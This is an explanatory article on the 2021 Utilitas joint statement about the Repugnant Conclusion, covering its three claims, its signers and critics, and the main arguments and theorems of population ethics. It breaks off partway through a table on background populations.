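# The 2021 joint statement on the Repugnant Conclusion and its critics

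## What the 29 authors agreed on, and the objections to a joint statement

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Most work in ethics and welfare economics assumes a fixed set of people and evaluates how well each of them fares. Population ethics lets the number of people vary, so it has to weigh a gain in the number of lives against a loss in their quality. According to Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, decisions about climate policy, health-care priorities, energy use and global catastrophic risks depend on such comparisons.

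On 13 April 2021 the journal *Utilitas* published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a five-page joint statement on the field's best-known problem. It had 29 authors, mostly philosophers and economists, and urged their colleagues to stop requiring every acceptable theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

### The Repugnant Conclusion in numbers

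A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in how many people exist and how well off those people are. Such a theory needs a measure of how good each whole life is for the person who lives it, and writers in the field usually use a number called the life's welfare level. Zero separates lives worth living from lives worth not living. The numbers in the examples are stipulated rather than measured.

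Two simple theories of value serve as reference points. Under total utilitarianism, an outcome is better the greater its total welfare, and under average utilitarianism, the greater its average welfare. The two theories always rank outcomes with the same number of people identically, because the average is the total divided by that number. Their rankings can differ when the number of people differs. For example, doubling a population while everyone stays at the same welfare level doubles the total but leaves the average unchanged.

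The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set the terms of the modern debate, gave the Repugnant Conclusion its name and standard wording. The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all enjoy a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". Philosophers call the first population A and the second Z.

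| Population | Number of lives | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| Z, at the break-even size | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion | 1 |
| Z, twice as large | 2 trillion | 1 | 2 trillion | 1 |

Any population of more than 1 trillion lives at welfare 1 has a larger total than A, so total utilitarianism ranks it higher. The same reasoning works with other figures. If A contains N people at welfare w, and everyone in Z has a positive welfare e, then Z has the larger total when it contains more than Nw/e people, however small e is. For example, cutting the welfare of each life in Z from 1 to 0.01 raises the break-even size from 1 trillion to 100 trillion.

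Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since A's average of 100 is higher than Z's average of 1 however many people Z contains. But it is still hard to believe, because it ranks a world with a single inhabitant at level 101 above a world of ten billion people at level 100.

The conclusion is a claim about which outcome is better. It does not imply that anyone should bring Z about, and the clause "other things being equal" sets aside whatever else might matter in a real choice. Parfit still found it unacceptable and looked for what he called Theory X, which Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, describe as a theory that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and the other paradoxes the field has faced from the start. Much of the later literature adopted that aim, and the statement is a protest against how far it did so.

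### What the signers agreed on

The signers agreed on three points, which they apply both to axiologies and to "social orderings", the economists' term for rankings of outcomes from a social point of view.

1. If an approach implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that alone is "not sufficient to conclude that the approach is inadequate". In other words, a minimally adequate candidate does not have to avoid it.
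2. Many plausible principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion, but this is no reason "to doubt the existence or coherence of ethics and value theory". Other reasons for moral scepticism may exist.
3. Properties of a theory besides its avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion are important, ought to receive weight, and "may prove decisive".

In Claim 1, the signers say that entailing the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate. A critic can still hold that the entailment counts against the theory, even heavily. Suppose, for example, that someone is 80 per cent confident that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. They can give total utilitarianism a probability of at most 20 per cent, because a theory cannot be more probable than anything it entails. But if each rival theory entails something else that the same person is 90 per cent confident is false, no rival can have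 a probability above 10 per cent, and total utilitarianism may still be more probable than any of them.

Someone who is certain that the Repugnant Conclusion is false cannot defend a theory that implies it by comparing that theory with its rivals, because a theory with a false implication is itself false. Such a person could accept claim 1 only by taking "adequate" to mean something weaker than "true", and the signers do not define the word. Claim 1 is therefore modest, but it does rule out treating the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion as beyond doubt, as much of the literature had done.

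Claim 2 is based on the impossibility theorems of population ethics, which prove that several principles, each plausible alone, cannot all be true. The statement cites proofs by Yew-Kwang Ng, who signed it, and Gustaf Arrhenius, who did not. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears 2020) explains why such proofs can look alarming. They appear to show that our considered moral beliefs contradict one another. If a moral theory needs consistency to have any justification, it may then seem that no moral theory is justified.

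In an online discussion after publication, one reader thought claim 2 was too quick, because if ethics rests on moral intuitions, each intuition that theorists have to abandon is a reason to trust the rest less. That is a fair point about how reliable intuitions are, but it is a weaker objection to claim 2, which is about whether ethics exists and is coherent. If five beliefs contradict each other, at least one must be false, but the other four may still be true.

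The signers then listed four things they were not claiming:

- They neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism or any other specific approach.
- They neither support nor oppose any population policy, and they say nothing about the empirical effects of population growth on sustainability or anything else.
- They take no position on whether avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is desirable in a theory, having denied only that it is necessary.
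- They neither assert nor deny that the Repugnant Conclusion is meaningful or well defined, or that the notion of a life worth living is.

The last of these is unusual in a consensus document, since people seldom sign a statement about a proposition while leaving open whether the proposition means anything. But the signers who doubt that the conclusion has a definite meaning could hardly have joined without this point.

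In their opening paragraphs, outside the numbered claims, the signers credit the Repugnant Conclusion with inspiring the pioneering stage of the field, but write that it "now receives too much focus" and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research. Critics objected to this judgement more than to claim 1.

### Who signed, and on what grounds

Four people led the project, according to *Mark Budolfson leads 29-author statement on the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021), a news item from the Center for Population-Level Bioethics (CPLB) at Rutgers University: Mark Budolfson of Rutgers, Stéphane Zuber of the Paris School of Economics, Johan Gustafsson (then at York) and Dean Spears of the University of Texas at Austin. Zuber is listed first only because the names are in reverse alphabetical order. Spears was the corresponding author.

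The signers came from philosophy, economics and demography, and from institutions in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia. Six gave an Oxford affiliation, among them John Broome, Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Four had posts at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Alexander Berger and Nick Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Michelle Hutchinson at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The most notable non-signer is Arrhenius, whose theorem the signers cite and who had written the 2020 chapter on climate policy with two of the organisers. No record shows whether anyone asked him to sign or whether he declined, so his absence is not evidence that he disagreed.

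The signers say they hold the three claims for different reasons. Each endorses at least one of the arguments in the second half of the statement, and some reject one or more of them. Some distrust the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. Others take the impossibility theorems as arguments in its favour, or find the same repugnance in rival theories when people are added to an existing population. Some think the conclusion makes no difference to any feasible choice. Others suspect that "barely worth living" has no clear meaning, or point out that on a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, there may be nothing wrong with the larger population.

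Some of these grounds are incompatible. If the Repugnant Conclusion has no clear meaning, it cannot be true, so a signer who thinks it has no clear meaning must think that a signer who believes it is mistaken. The 29 signatures therefore should not be counted like the reports of 29 independent witnesses. The variety of grounds does lend some support to claim 1, which needs only one of them to be sound. When two grounds exclude each other, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance to the conclusion being true and a 20 per cent chance to its being meaningless already gives a 50 per cent chance to its not being false, and so should not dismiss a theory merely for entailing it.

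The signers also appeal to Parfit, quoting a late paper from 2017 in which he called part of his earlier reasoning a "mistake", on the ground that a strong argument does not fail merely because its conclusion seems implausible. They add that Parfit might never have accepted their three claims.

### Objections to a joint statement

Three days after publication, CPLB reported that the statement was the most downloaded paper in *Utilitas* and that Simon Beard of Cambridge had called it "an epoch-defining paper" on Twitter. By May 2026 it had 41 citations in Scopus, according to the Australian National University's research portal. No journal article devoted to rebutting the statement seems to have followed. The direct criticism came from readers in online discussions, who mostly objected to the decision to publish such a document, and one of the sharpest critics agreed with every claim in it.

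The most common complaint was that the statement contains little new argument. Its summaries of the case against the intuition draw on work by Broome, Torbjörn Tännsjö, Michael Huemer and others, some of it decades old. One critic asked what use it would be for a group of utilitarians to publish a paper announcing that the usual objections to utilitarianism fail for the usual reasons. Another thought that no journal would have accepted the piece without so many distinguished names on it. It appeared first under "Articles" in the December 2021 issue of Utilitas, and the Australian portal lists it as peer-reviewed, so it has the standing of a research paper, although its authors do not present it as a discovery.

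Spears replied that the statement does take a substantive position in population ethics, citing claim 1. He seems right, since anyone who thinks that entailing the Repugnant Conclusion refutes a theory must reject claim 1, and plenty of philosophers have argued as though it does. But the critics had objected that the statement said nothing new, and a substantive claim can still be old. Other defenders conceded that it was not new and asked what the signers should have done instead, since journals do not print arguments that Huemer or Tännsjö has already made. If a field has failed to respond to good reasons for years, a summary that people will read may do more good than another original paper. Short collective letters like this are common in the natural sciences.

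The critics' second complaint was that good arguments need no signatures, and that adding them puts pressure on others to agree. One reader cited Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, who argued in *The New York Times* in 2019 that philosophers should not sign petitions. Callard objected to the politicisation of philosophy itself, not to philosophers engaging in politics, and held that philosophers should settle disagreements about the conduct of their profession by philosophical argument. The reader admitted that the *Utilitas* statement is not exactly a petition. It demands nothing from an institution, and about half of it consists of arguments with references. Callard's argument does apply to the part where the signers ask the field to change its priorities, because there they offer little besides their shared judgement.

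Spears answered that economists have worked in population ethics from the beginning, that they collaborate more than philosophers do, and that they sometimes write for policymakers. Multi-author statements are ordinary in climate research and in public health, such as those from the commissions convened by *The Lancet*, and Spears had seen colleagues in his own field of sanitation in developing countries do something similar. This explains why the form felt natural to the organisers, but it does not quite answer the objection. A health commission usually pools evidence that no single member could gather or check, whereas any competent reader working alone can assess the arguments about populations A and Z.

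A better answer came from a commenter who argued that authority had shaped the debate long before 2021. Parfit more or less founded the field on the premise that its task was to find a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Many moral philosophers revere him, and most academic work accepted the premise. The name also labels the conclusion unacceptable before students have heard an argument. The imagined manifesto by utilitarians has no such history to correct, because nobody set up normative ethics to defeat utilitarianism. On this view, the 29 names partly offset an existing bias. The commenter's history is broadly fair, and it justifies telling the field that serious people dissent, but not that they are right.

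The statement cannot show how many people dissent. The same critic who cited Callard contrasted it with the IGM panel, which polls prominent economists and reports how their answers are distributed. The organisers of the statement published only the names of those who agreed. Thirty equally eminent scholars might hold that the Repugnant Conclusion matters a great deal, and readers would have no way to know. One defender still valued the document as a kind of survey, since it revealed that several leading moral philosophers will tolerate a conclusion that others find absurd. It does reveal this, which is useful for claim 1, but it doesn't show what the majority thinks.

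The remaining worries were about incentives. One critic worried that if joint statements became common, a moderately well-known academic might sign one without much thought, to publish alongside famous co-authors. A prominent academic might gather signatures for a declaration that his own subfield deserves more attention, then use it to raise money. A junior researcher with a promising idea about the Repugnant Conclusion might drop it after hearing from colleagues that the experts have moved on. The critic accused none of the signers of any of this, and later expected Spears's private reply to show that the concerns were minor in practice. Spears replied publicly that academic publishing has never been free of incentives, since some people gain by exaggerating their disagreements to start a career and others by defending old views to keep one.

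No evidence of a chilling effect has appeared, though a paper that somebody decided not to write would leave little trace. At least one signer, Broome, has kept working on the subject. His *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, which *Theoria* accepted in September 2025, examines Parfit's argument from a weak and plausible premise to a repugnant conclusion, and treats it as an important example of a fallacy. But the worry was about people at the start of their careers, and Broome was a senior figure with nothing to fear from a consensus.

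### Less attention, but no view on desirability

The signers say that the Repugnant Conclusion gets too much attention, and also that they take no position on whether avoiding it is desirable. These positions are consistent, because a property can be desirable and still over-studied if forty years of work have used up most of what there was to learn. But claim 1, that avoiding the conclusion is not necessary, does not show that it gets too much attention. Researchers may sensibly make something their central goal without regarding it as necessary, as engineers do with fuel economy. The signers need a further premise about how much avoidance matters compared with whatever the field is neglecting. If avoidance were so desirable that almost nothing could outweigh it, decades of concentrated effort would be about right. In calling for less attention, the signers therefore assume some limit on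 the importance of avoidance, though they decline to set one in their third disclaimer.

Claim 3, that other properties matter and might settle the choice between theories, supplies part of the missing premise. The signers do not specify these properties or estimate how much of the literature the Repugnant Conclusion takes up. A commenter sympathetic to their complaint saw this as the statement's main weakness, because philosophers who succeeded in ending a stale debate, such as W. V. Quine on meaning or Peter Strawson on moral responsibility, gave their colleagues something else to work on. Another reader found an alternative in the closing paragraphs, though these offer a general direction and hardly a research programme. There the signers stress that many public decisions affect the size of the future population and that population ethics is "not simply an academic exercise".

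Spears was blunter than the group in his companion essay *The repugnant conclusion is a puzzle that has occupied philosophers and economists* (2021), where he wrote that it "may be time to move on". He later asked readers not to confuse that essay, or his technical paper with Budolfson from the same month, with the statement all 29 signed. The request is reasonable because several of the signers could accept claim 1 and still think that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is a considerable merit in a theory.

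## Comparing two separate populations: can the intuition of repugnance be trusted?

Parfit found it hard to believe that Z could be better than A, and most philosophers seem to agree. Their case against the Repugnant Conclusion starts from this intuition, so how much a theory gains by avoiding the conclusion depends on how reliable the intuition is.

### Four possible sources of error

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is true and that four kinds of error may explain why people reject it. Zuber and colleagues list the same four.

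One reason to distrust the intuition is that nobody can picture huge numbers, a point Broome has also made. Beyond a certain size, all quantities seem much alike, so a billion people feel like a million. Someone comparing A with Z will respond to how well each person fares and barely register how many people there are. Since Z's only advantage is its size, this way of judging favours A whether or not A is better.

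Small-number versions of the problem are the best answer to the worry that large numbers distort the intuition. The economist Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, illustrates the conclusion with 10 people at welfare 10 and 101 people at welfare 1. Anyone can picture a hundred people, so size can hardly explain why someone would still prefer the group of ten. Gustafsson (2022), in *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, blames extreme trade-offs instead of large numbers as such. That diagnosis covers some small cases, though a tenfold difference in welfare doesn't seem very extreme. He must also explain why people's judgements are so systematic, since one might expect confusion to produce scattered answers.

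People may also picture themselves in the two populations and ask which they would rather join. Everyone would rather live at 100 than at 1, but this preference ignores the extra people who get to live in Z. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, points out that anyone who judges this way should add that they would probably not exist in A. Suppose A has 10 billion people at 100, Z has 2 trillion at 1, and someone is equally likely to be any of 2 trillion possible people. Their chance of existing in A is 0.5 per cent, which gives an expected welfare of 0.5, compared with a certain welfare of 1 in Z. But this calculation treats never existing as a welfare of zero and so reproduces total utilitarianism, so it can't independently support that theory. A defender of the intuition can also say that they judged as a spectator, without asking which population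 to join.

Huemer adds that people are bad at compounding small quantities. In one study, people were more willing to wear seat belts when psychologists told them the lifetime risk of injury rather than the risk per trip. Most people also guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be less than a hundred feet thick after fifty folds, when the answer is about 18 million miles. These errors concern risks and thicknesses, which everyone agrees add up, but the dispute is about whether the value of separate lives adds up in the same way.

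Finally, people may mistake a barely good life for a bad one. Judging a whole life means weighing many goods and bads, and Huemer doubts that intuition can reliably tell a life at welfare level 2 from one at −1. Tännsjö suggests that lives in Z may resemble ordinary lives in well-ordered countries. Researchers could test this explanation by raising the larger population's welfare level well above zero and seeing whether people still prefer the smaller population.

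### Experiments on lay intuitions

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) reported nine online experiments, with 5,776 participants in all, in *Population ethical intuitions*. In one, they asked people to compare 1,000 people at welfare 100, on a scale from −100 to 100, with larger populations at lower levels. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages of resources. They told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the smaller population was definitely better) through 4 (the two were equally good) to 7 (the larger was definitely better). The analysis covered 461 people, of whom 213 judged happy populations and the rest judged unhappy ones.

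| Larger happy population | Average answer, gut reaction | Average answer, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Every larger population had at least 50 times the total welfare of the smaller one. Participants still favoured the smaller population once the larger one's welfare level fell to 50, halfway to the greatest bliss imaginable. Nobody who understood the scale would mistake such a life for a bad one, so that mistake can't fully explain the preference. Raising the population from 100,000 to a billion moved the average answer by less than 0.3 points. An inability to grasp large numbers could explain this, but Caviola and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits equally well, which is that people may demand a minimum average level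 of welfare that no increase in numbers can replace.

In another experiment, with 825 people, participants strongly preferred 4,000 people at happiness level 60 to 6,000 people at level 40, although total happiness is 240,000 in both cases. Only 35 per cent of those judging happy populations calculated the totals correctly, which supports the worry about compounding. But the pattern was the same among participants who answered all the questions about totals and averages correctly, so arithmetic errors do not explain the preference.

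The worry about barely good lives also had some support. In the experiment with 1,000 people at 100, the researchers excluded 159 of 622 recruits for misunderstanding the zero point, and 96 of these thought that someone at zero would feel extremely unhappy. Including them did not change the pattern of results. Reflection moved answers towards the larger total, though not past the midpoint at level 50. None of these comparisons had a population near level 1, so the researchers' claim that people would prefer the smaller population there is only a prediction. Reinstein, who summarised two outside evaluations of the work for The Unjournal, called it a strong start that needs follow-up.

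### From A to Z in small steps

A better-supported argument can outweigh even a fairly reliable intuition. The best-known argument for the Repugnant Conclusion goes back to Parfit, who treated it as a paradox. Tännsjö and Huemer later used versions of it to defend the conclusion. Suppose A contains 100 people at welfare 100.

1. Raise those 100 people to 101 and add another 100 people at 20. The original people gain, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the result, A+, seems better than A.
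2. Put all 200 people at 70. The best-off lose 31 each and the others gain 50 each. The total, the average and equality all rise, so the result, B, seems better than A+.
3. Repeat with the new population. Each round raises everyone by 1 per cent, adds as many newcomers at a fifth of the round's starting level, and then puts everyone at 70 per cent of that starting level.

| Population | Members | Total | Average |
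|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 at 101 and 100 at 20 | 12,100 | 60.5 |
| B | 200 at 70 | 14,000 | 70 |
| B+ | 200 at 70.7 and 200 at 14 | 16,940 | 42.35 |
| C | 400 at 49 | 19,600 | 49 |
| Z, after 13 rounds | 819,200 at about 0.97 | about 794,000 | about 0.97 |

After n rounds there are 100 × 2ⁿ people at a welfare of 100 × 0.7ⁿ. Z is better than A if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. The same procedure works for an A of any size and can bring welfare as close to zero as one likes. Huemer needs only one round. He starts with a million people at 100, raises them to 101 while adding 99 million people at 1, and then puts all 100 million at 3. The slower version is more persuasive because the best-off never lose more than the worst-off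 gain.

Anyone who denies that Z is better must reject one of three premises:

- **Adding worthwhile lives while benefiting everyone else is an improvement.** Average utilitarians reject this, since the average falls from 100 to 60.5. Critical-level utilitarians reject it when the newcomers are too far below the critical level. The variable-value views described by Ng and Thomas Hurka, on which added lives contribute less as the population grows, also conflict with it.
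- **Levelling is an improvement when it raises both the total and the average.** Parfit's perfectionism, on which losing the best things in life can outweigh any other gain, conflicts with this. So does Theodore Sider's variable-value view, which Sider himself seems to have given up.
- **"Better than" is transitive.** Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny this, and in Huemer's analysis Jan Narveson's person-affecting view conflicts with it too.

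Huemer defends the addition premise by arguing that everyone who would exist in either A or A+ has a self-interested reason to prefer A+. An egalitarian may object that the newcomers bring inequality. Tännsjö replies that the newcomers would otherwise not exist and so have no complaint. One argument for transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with and less money.

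### The impossibility theorems

A compact version of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems appears in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022). No ranking of populations meets all four of these conditions:

1. **Transitivity.** If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.
2. **Dominance Addition.** Adding lives worth living, while raising the welfare of everyone already there, makes a population better.
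3. **Inequality Aversion.** Take any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest. If enough other people are at the lowest, it would be better for everyone to be at the middle level.
4. **Avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion.** For some population of excellent lives, no population of lives barely worth living is better.

The proof is the argument from A to Z in general form. Inequality Aversion is weaker than its name suggests, since a theory can satisfy it while requiring that a hundred people rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10. Arrhenius also derives it from Non-Elitism, a condition that is even harder to deny. Under Non-Elitism, roughly, a slight loss to one of the best-off is worth accepting if enough of the worst-off each gain at least as much.

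Since the four conditions cannot all hold, the probabilities that someone gives to their being false must add up to at least 100 per cent. Anyone who gives each of the first three a 5 per cent chance of being false must therefore give the Repugnant Conclusion at least an 85 per cent chance of being true. Anyone who gives the conclusion only a 5 per cent chance must give the other three conditions chances of being false that total at least 95 per cent, an average of nearly a third each. Some signers reason in the first way and treat the theorems as arguments for the conclusion. A person who finds all four conditions equally hard to give up may instead doubt that any axiology is satisfactory. If a satisfactory axiology has to meet all four, the theorem proves that none exists.

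The debunking arguments favour accepting the conclusion, because they cast more doubt on the intuition about Z than on the premises. A+ and B contain only 200 people, all with lives well above zero. But the premises have to hold in every round, including those where lives are near zero, and a critic can say that their appeal comes from the early rounds.

### The cost of avoiding the conclusion

Critical-level utilitarianism values each life at its welfare minus a fixed critical level. If that level is 10, a population at welfare 1 has negative value however large it is, so Z is worse than A. In the sequence above, the additions in the first three rounds count as improvements, but the fourth round adds 800 people at a welfare of about 6.9, which makes things worse.

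The problem appears when the choice is between adding different people. One new life at −20 counts as −30. Four new lives at 1 count as −9 each, or −36 together, so adding the miserable life counts as better than adding four lives worth living. Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. Average utilitarianism also implies it. In an example from Sakamoto, a population of 10 people at 10 can gain either 100 people at 1 or one person at −1. Adding the 100 people lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding the one person lowers it only to 9.

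Huemer points to a worse implication: for any population of tormented people, some population of lives barely worth living would be worse. With a critical level of 10, a million people at −100 count as −110 million, and 13 million people at 1 count as −117 million. The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson accept this. Lowering the critical level reduces the problem but brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough lives just above the critical level can outweigh excellent ones. Even at a level of 10, 9,001 people at 11 outrank 100 people at 100.

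Sakamoto proves that a theory can avoid both conclusions and keep four standard axioms. Anonymity makes it irrelevant who has which welfare level. Strong Pareto counts a gain to someone as an improvement if nobody loses, and the Pigou-Dalton principle holds that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person does not make things worse. Extended continuity rules out certain abrupt reversals when welfare levels change slightly. The ranking that satisfies all four scores a population as

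f(Σ g(uᵢ)) + (∏ max(uᵢ, 0))^(1/n),

where uᵢ is the welfare of person i and n is the number of people. The function g can give extra weight to the worse-off, and f puts a ceiling on the contribution of the total. The second term is the geometric mean, which drops to zero if anyone is at zero or below. Suppose f runs from 0 to 50 for positive totals. A population at 1 can then never score more than 51, while a population at 100 always scores more than 100.

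This ranking gives up the principle that adding one person at zero need not make things worse if everyone else gains enough. Sakamoto imagines a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people. If they are all at 100, adding one person at zero cuts the score from about 150 to about 50, and no further gain to the others can restore it. A different ranking keeps the principle and drops extended continuity, but then one life slightly below zero outweighs any amount of happiness. Sakamoto finds both results unacceptable and shows that slightly stronger versions of the two requirements bring back the impossibility. Sakamoto cites the 2021 statement and takes no side on whether a theory should avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

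### Imprecision and lexical views

In 2016, Parfit published a reason for rejecting a premise, a year before he conceded that an implausible conclusion does not defeat a strong argument. He thought that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that they were not exactly equal either, and called them "imprecisely" equal. This relation is not transitive. A career as a doctor may be imprecisely as good as one as a writer, and also imprecisely as good as one as a slightly less successful writer, even though the more successful writing career is plainly better than the other.

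Parfit applied the idea to the levelling step. B has more total welfare and more equality than A+, but the best lives in A+ are of higher quality. He held that because these values conflict, the two populations are only imprecisely equal. The argument then fails at this step, and A can still be better than Z. He conceded that it seems implausible for such a small loss of quality to matter so much (in his example the best lives fall from 101 to 99), but he found it much harder to believe that Z is better than A. He can therefore reject a premise, as his later standard requires, though much of his case for rejecting it is still that Z seems so bad.

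Arrhenius doubts that this version of imprecision works, although he had urged it on Parfit, who adopted it at the last minute. In Parfit's example, the worse-off rise from 95 to 99, and they may gain the same high-quality goods that the best-off lose. The change would then involve a small loss and a larger gain in one value, with no conflict between values. Lives in Z might also contain all the best things and still be barely worth living, for example sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering. Parfit called this version "Roller-Coaster Z" and set it aside. But if imprecision cannot rule out that Roller-Coaster Z is better than A, it cannot rule out that a drab Z of muzak and potatoes is better than A either, because everyone in some drab Z is slightly better off than everyone in Roller-Coaster Z.

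Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz refined Parfit's proposal in 2022 by letting incomparability come in degrees, so that each population in such a sequence may be "almost better" than the one before. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, reply that this proposal faces a serious problem if its defenders resist the addition step by appealing to inequality. Suppose one population has 100 people at welfare level 10, and a second has 100 people at 12 and 100 more at 50. If inequality prevents the second population from being better than the first, the second also can't be better than a population of 200 people at 11, which is at least as good as the first, even though everyone in the second population is better off than anyone at 11.

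Stefánsson signed the 2021 statement, and in this paper he and Arrhenius call the Repugnant Conclusion a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal. Claim 1 is compatible with this view. They even ask why someone should give up the Pareto principle before giving up trying to avoid the conclusion.

Lexical views hold that enough excellent lives outrank any number of barely good ones, much as every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B. This explains the intuition about A and Z rather than just restating it, especially if the excellent lives contain goods that the others lack. *Mediocre masses are not what's repugnant*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that the usual aversion may come more from the loss of life's best moments than from low average welfare.

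Lexical theorists have difficulty saying where the break lies. Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing Mozart's music, even if Haydn's remained. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly inferior, so it is hard to see why the gap between them would be unbridgeable. A lexical theorist who wants no sharp break can deny transitivity, as Temkin and Rachels do, or deny that a finite number of slight steps leads from an excellent life to a barely good one. Arrhenius and Stefánsson answer that a slight change in the odds of a lottery can make the difference between two lives as small as one likes. They allow that incomparability might make it more plausible that the break has no exact location, but any such view still violates Non-Elitism.

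Tännsjö objects that appealing to lexical views changes the subject, because the conclusion should seem repugnant in every concrete version of the case. He imagines an A of ten billion contented blue whales, with 1,000 units of happiness each, and a Z of ordinary people with 1 unit each. The whales have no art or science to lose, and the preference for A fades. But the Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about every population of excellent lives, so a single A that no Z is better than would refute it, as Tännsjö concedes. A lexical theorist can accept that some Z is better than the whale population and still deny that any Z is better than a human A.

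### Two routes around the intuition

Some signers reach claim 1 without relying on a judgement about whether A or Z is better. One argument starts from Broome's doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context. We can easily say that one life is better than another, but we can't compare a life with never existing in the same way, because a person who never exists has no welfare level. Zuber and colleagues add that whether an extra life improves a population may depend on the full ranking of populations. In that case, a theory determines the zero level, so we can't use that level beforehand to test the theory.

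Arrhenius defines a neutral life without comparing it to non-existence. A component of a life is neutral if the life would be equally good without it, and a whole life is neutral if it is as good for the person as such a component. For a hedonist, an experience that is neither pleasant nor painful would be a neutral component. This definition gives some theories of welfare a usable zero point, but it helps less if the value of a life depends on how its parts fit together.

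The person-affecting route applies when A and Z have no members in common. Suppose a life barely worth living is the best life each person in Z could have had. None of them would have been better off if A had existed instead, because they would not have existed. A person-affecting theorist may then see no reason to prefer A, and Zuber and colleagues describe Z as "at least as good" on such a view. This is weaker than the Repugnant Conclusion, on which Z is better, but it contradicts the intuition that A is better.

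The argument depends on the populations being separate. In Huemer's one-round example, the million people in A also exist in Z, at a welfare level of 3 instead of 100, so A is better on Narveson's view. That view also has the troubling implication that creating ten billion people in constant agony would be an improvement if existing people gained slightly from it, because those ten billion would otherwise have had no welfare level at all. Some person-affecting theorists avoid this implication by holding that existence can be worse for someone than never existing, but never better.

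## Adding people to a population that already exists

Parfit's comparison of A with Z leaves out everyone outside those two populations. In any real choice, some people exist whichever option is chosen, including at least the people of the past. These people are the background population. Total and critical-level utilitarianism can ignore them, because on these views the value a life adds doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Average utilitarianism must count them, because a new life's effect on the average depends on who already exists. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) use the background population to argue that theories with a reputation for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion imply something just as repugnant.

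### A broader definition

Spears and Budolfson accept that average utilitarianism ranks A above Z, but they object that the usual definitions of the Repugnant Conclusion cover only cases without a background population. They propose a broader definition. A theory implies the broader conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives and any welfare level barely above zero, there is some background population to which adding enough lives at that level would be better than adding the excellent lives. The background population may be empty, so every theory that implies Parfit's conclusion also implies this one.

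The proof for average utilitarianism starts with an existing population of m people at welfare level zero. The choice is between adding n people at a high level u and adding k people at a tiny positive level e.

1. Adding the excellent lives makes the average nu/(m + n). This is below e if m is greater than n(u/e − 1), so choose a background that large.
2. Adding the poor lives makes the average ke/(m + k), which gets as close to e as one likes as k grows.
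3. For a large enough k, adding the poor lives therefore gives the higher average.

The proof still works if any fixed number of terrible lives are added along with the poor ones, because the average still approaches e as k grows. Spears and Budolfson call this result the unrestricted "very repugnant conclusion", adapting a term from Arrhenius. The background lives can also all be worth living instead of neutral, as long as their welfare is below e.

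The general theorem covers total, average and variable-value utilitarianism, among others. Its main condition, Aggregation, is roughly that what happens to a small group hardly affects the value of a population if enough other people all have the same welfare. The theorem doesn't cover critical-level utilitarianism with a positive level, which violates another condition, that a larger and happier population is better than a smaller one when both are perfectly equal and have positive welfare. It also doesn't cover maximin, which judges a population by its worst-off member and violates Aggregation.

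To include these theories, Spears and Budolfson broaden the definition again, so that the tiny benefits can go to people who already exist. Suppose the existing population is one person at −101. We could add a million people at 100, or we could add a million people at −100 and raise the existing person to −100.5. Maximin ranks the second option higher, because its worst-off person is at −100.5 rather than −101. This is a terrible result, but it comes from giving absolute priority to the worst-off and has little to do with Parfit's worry about numbers outweighing quality.

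Bill Anglin had already noticed in 1977 that the average principle sometimes leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and Arrhenius extended the proof to Ng's variable-value theory.

### The same choice with two backgrounds

Suppose a million people already exist, and the options are to add 10 people at 100 or 2,000 people at 1.

| Background | Average after adding 10 at 100 | Average after adding 2,000 at 1 |
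|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 at 0 | about 0.0010 | about 0.0020 |
| 1,000,000 at 50 | about 50.0005 | about 49.902 |

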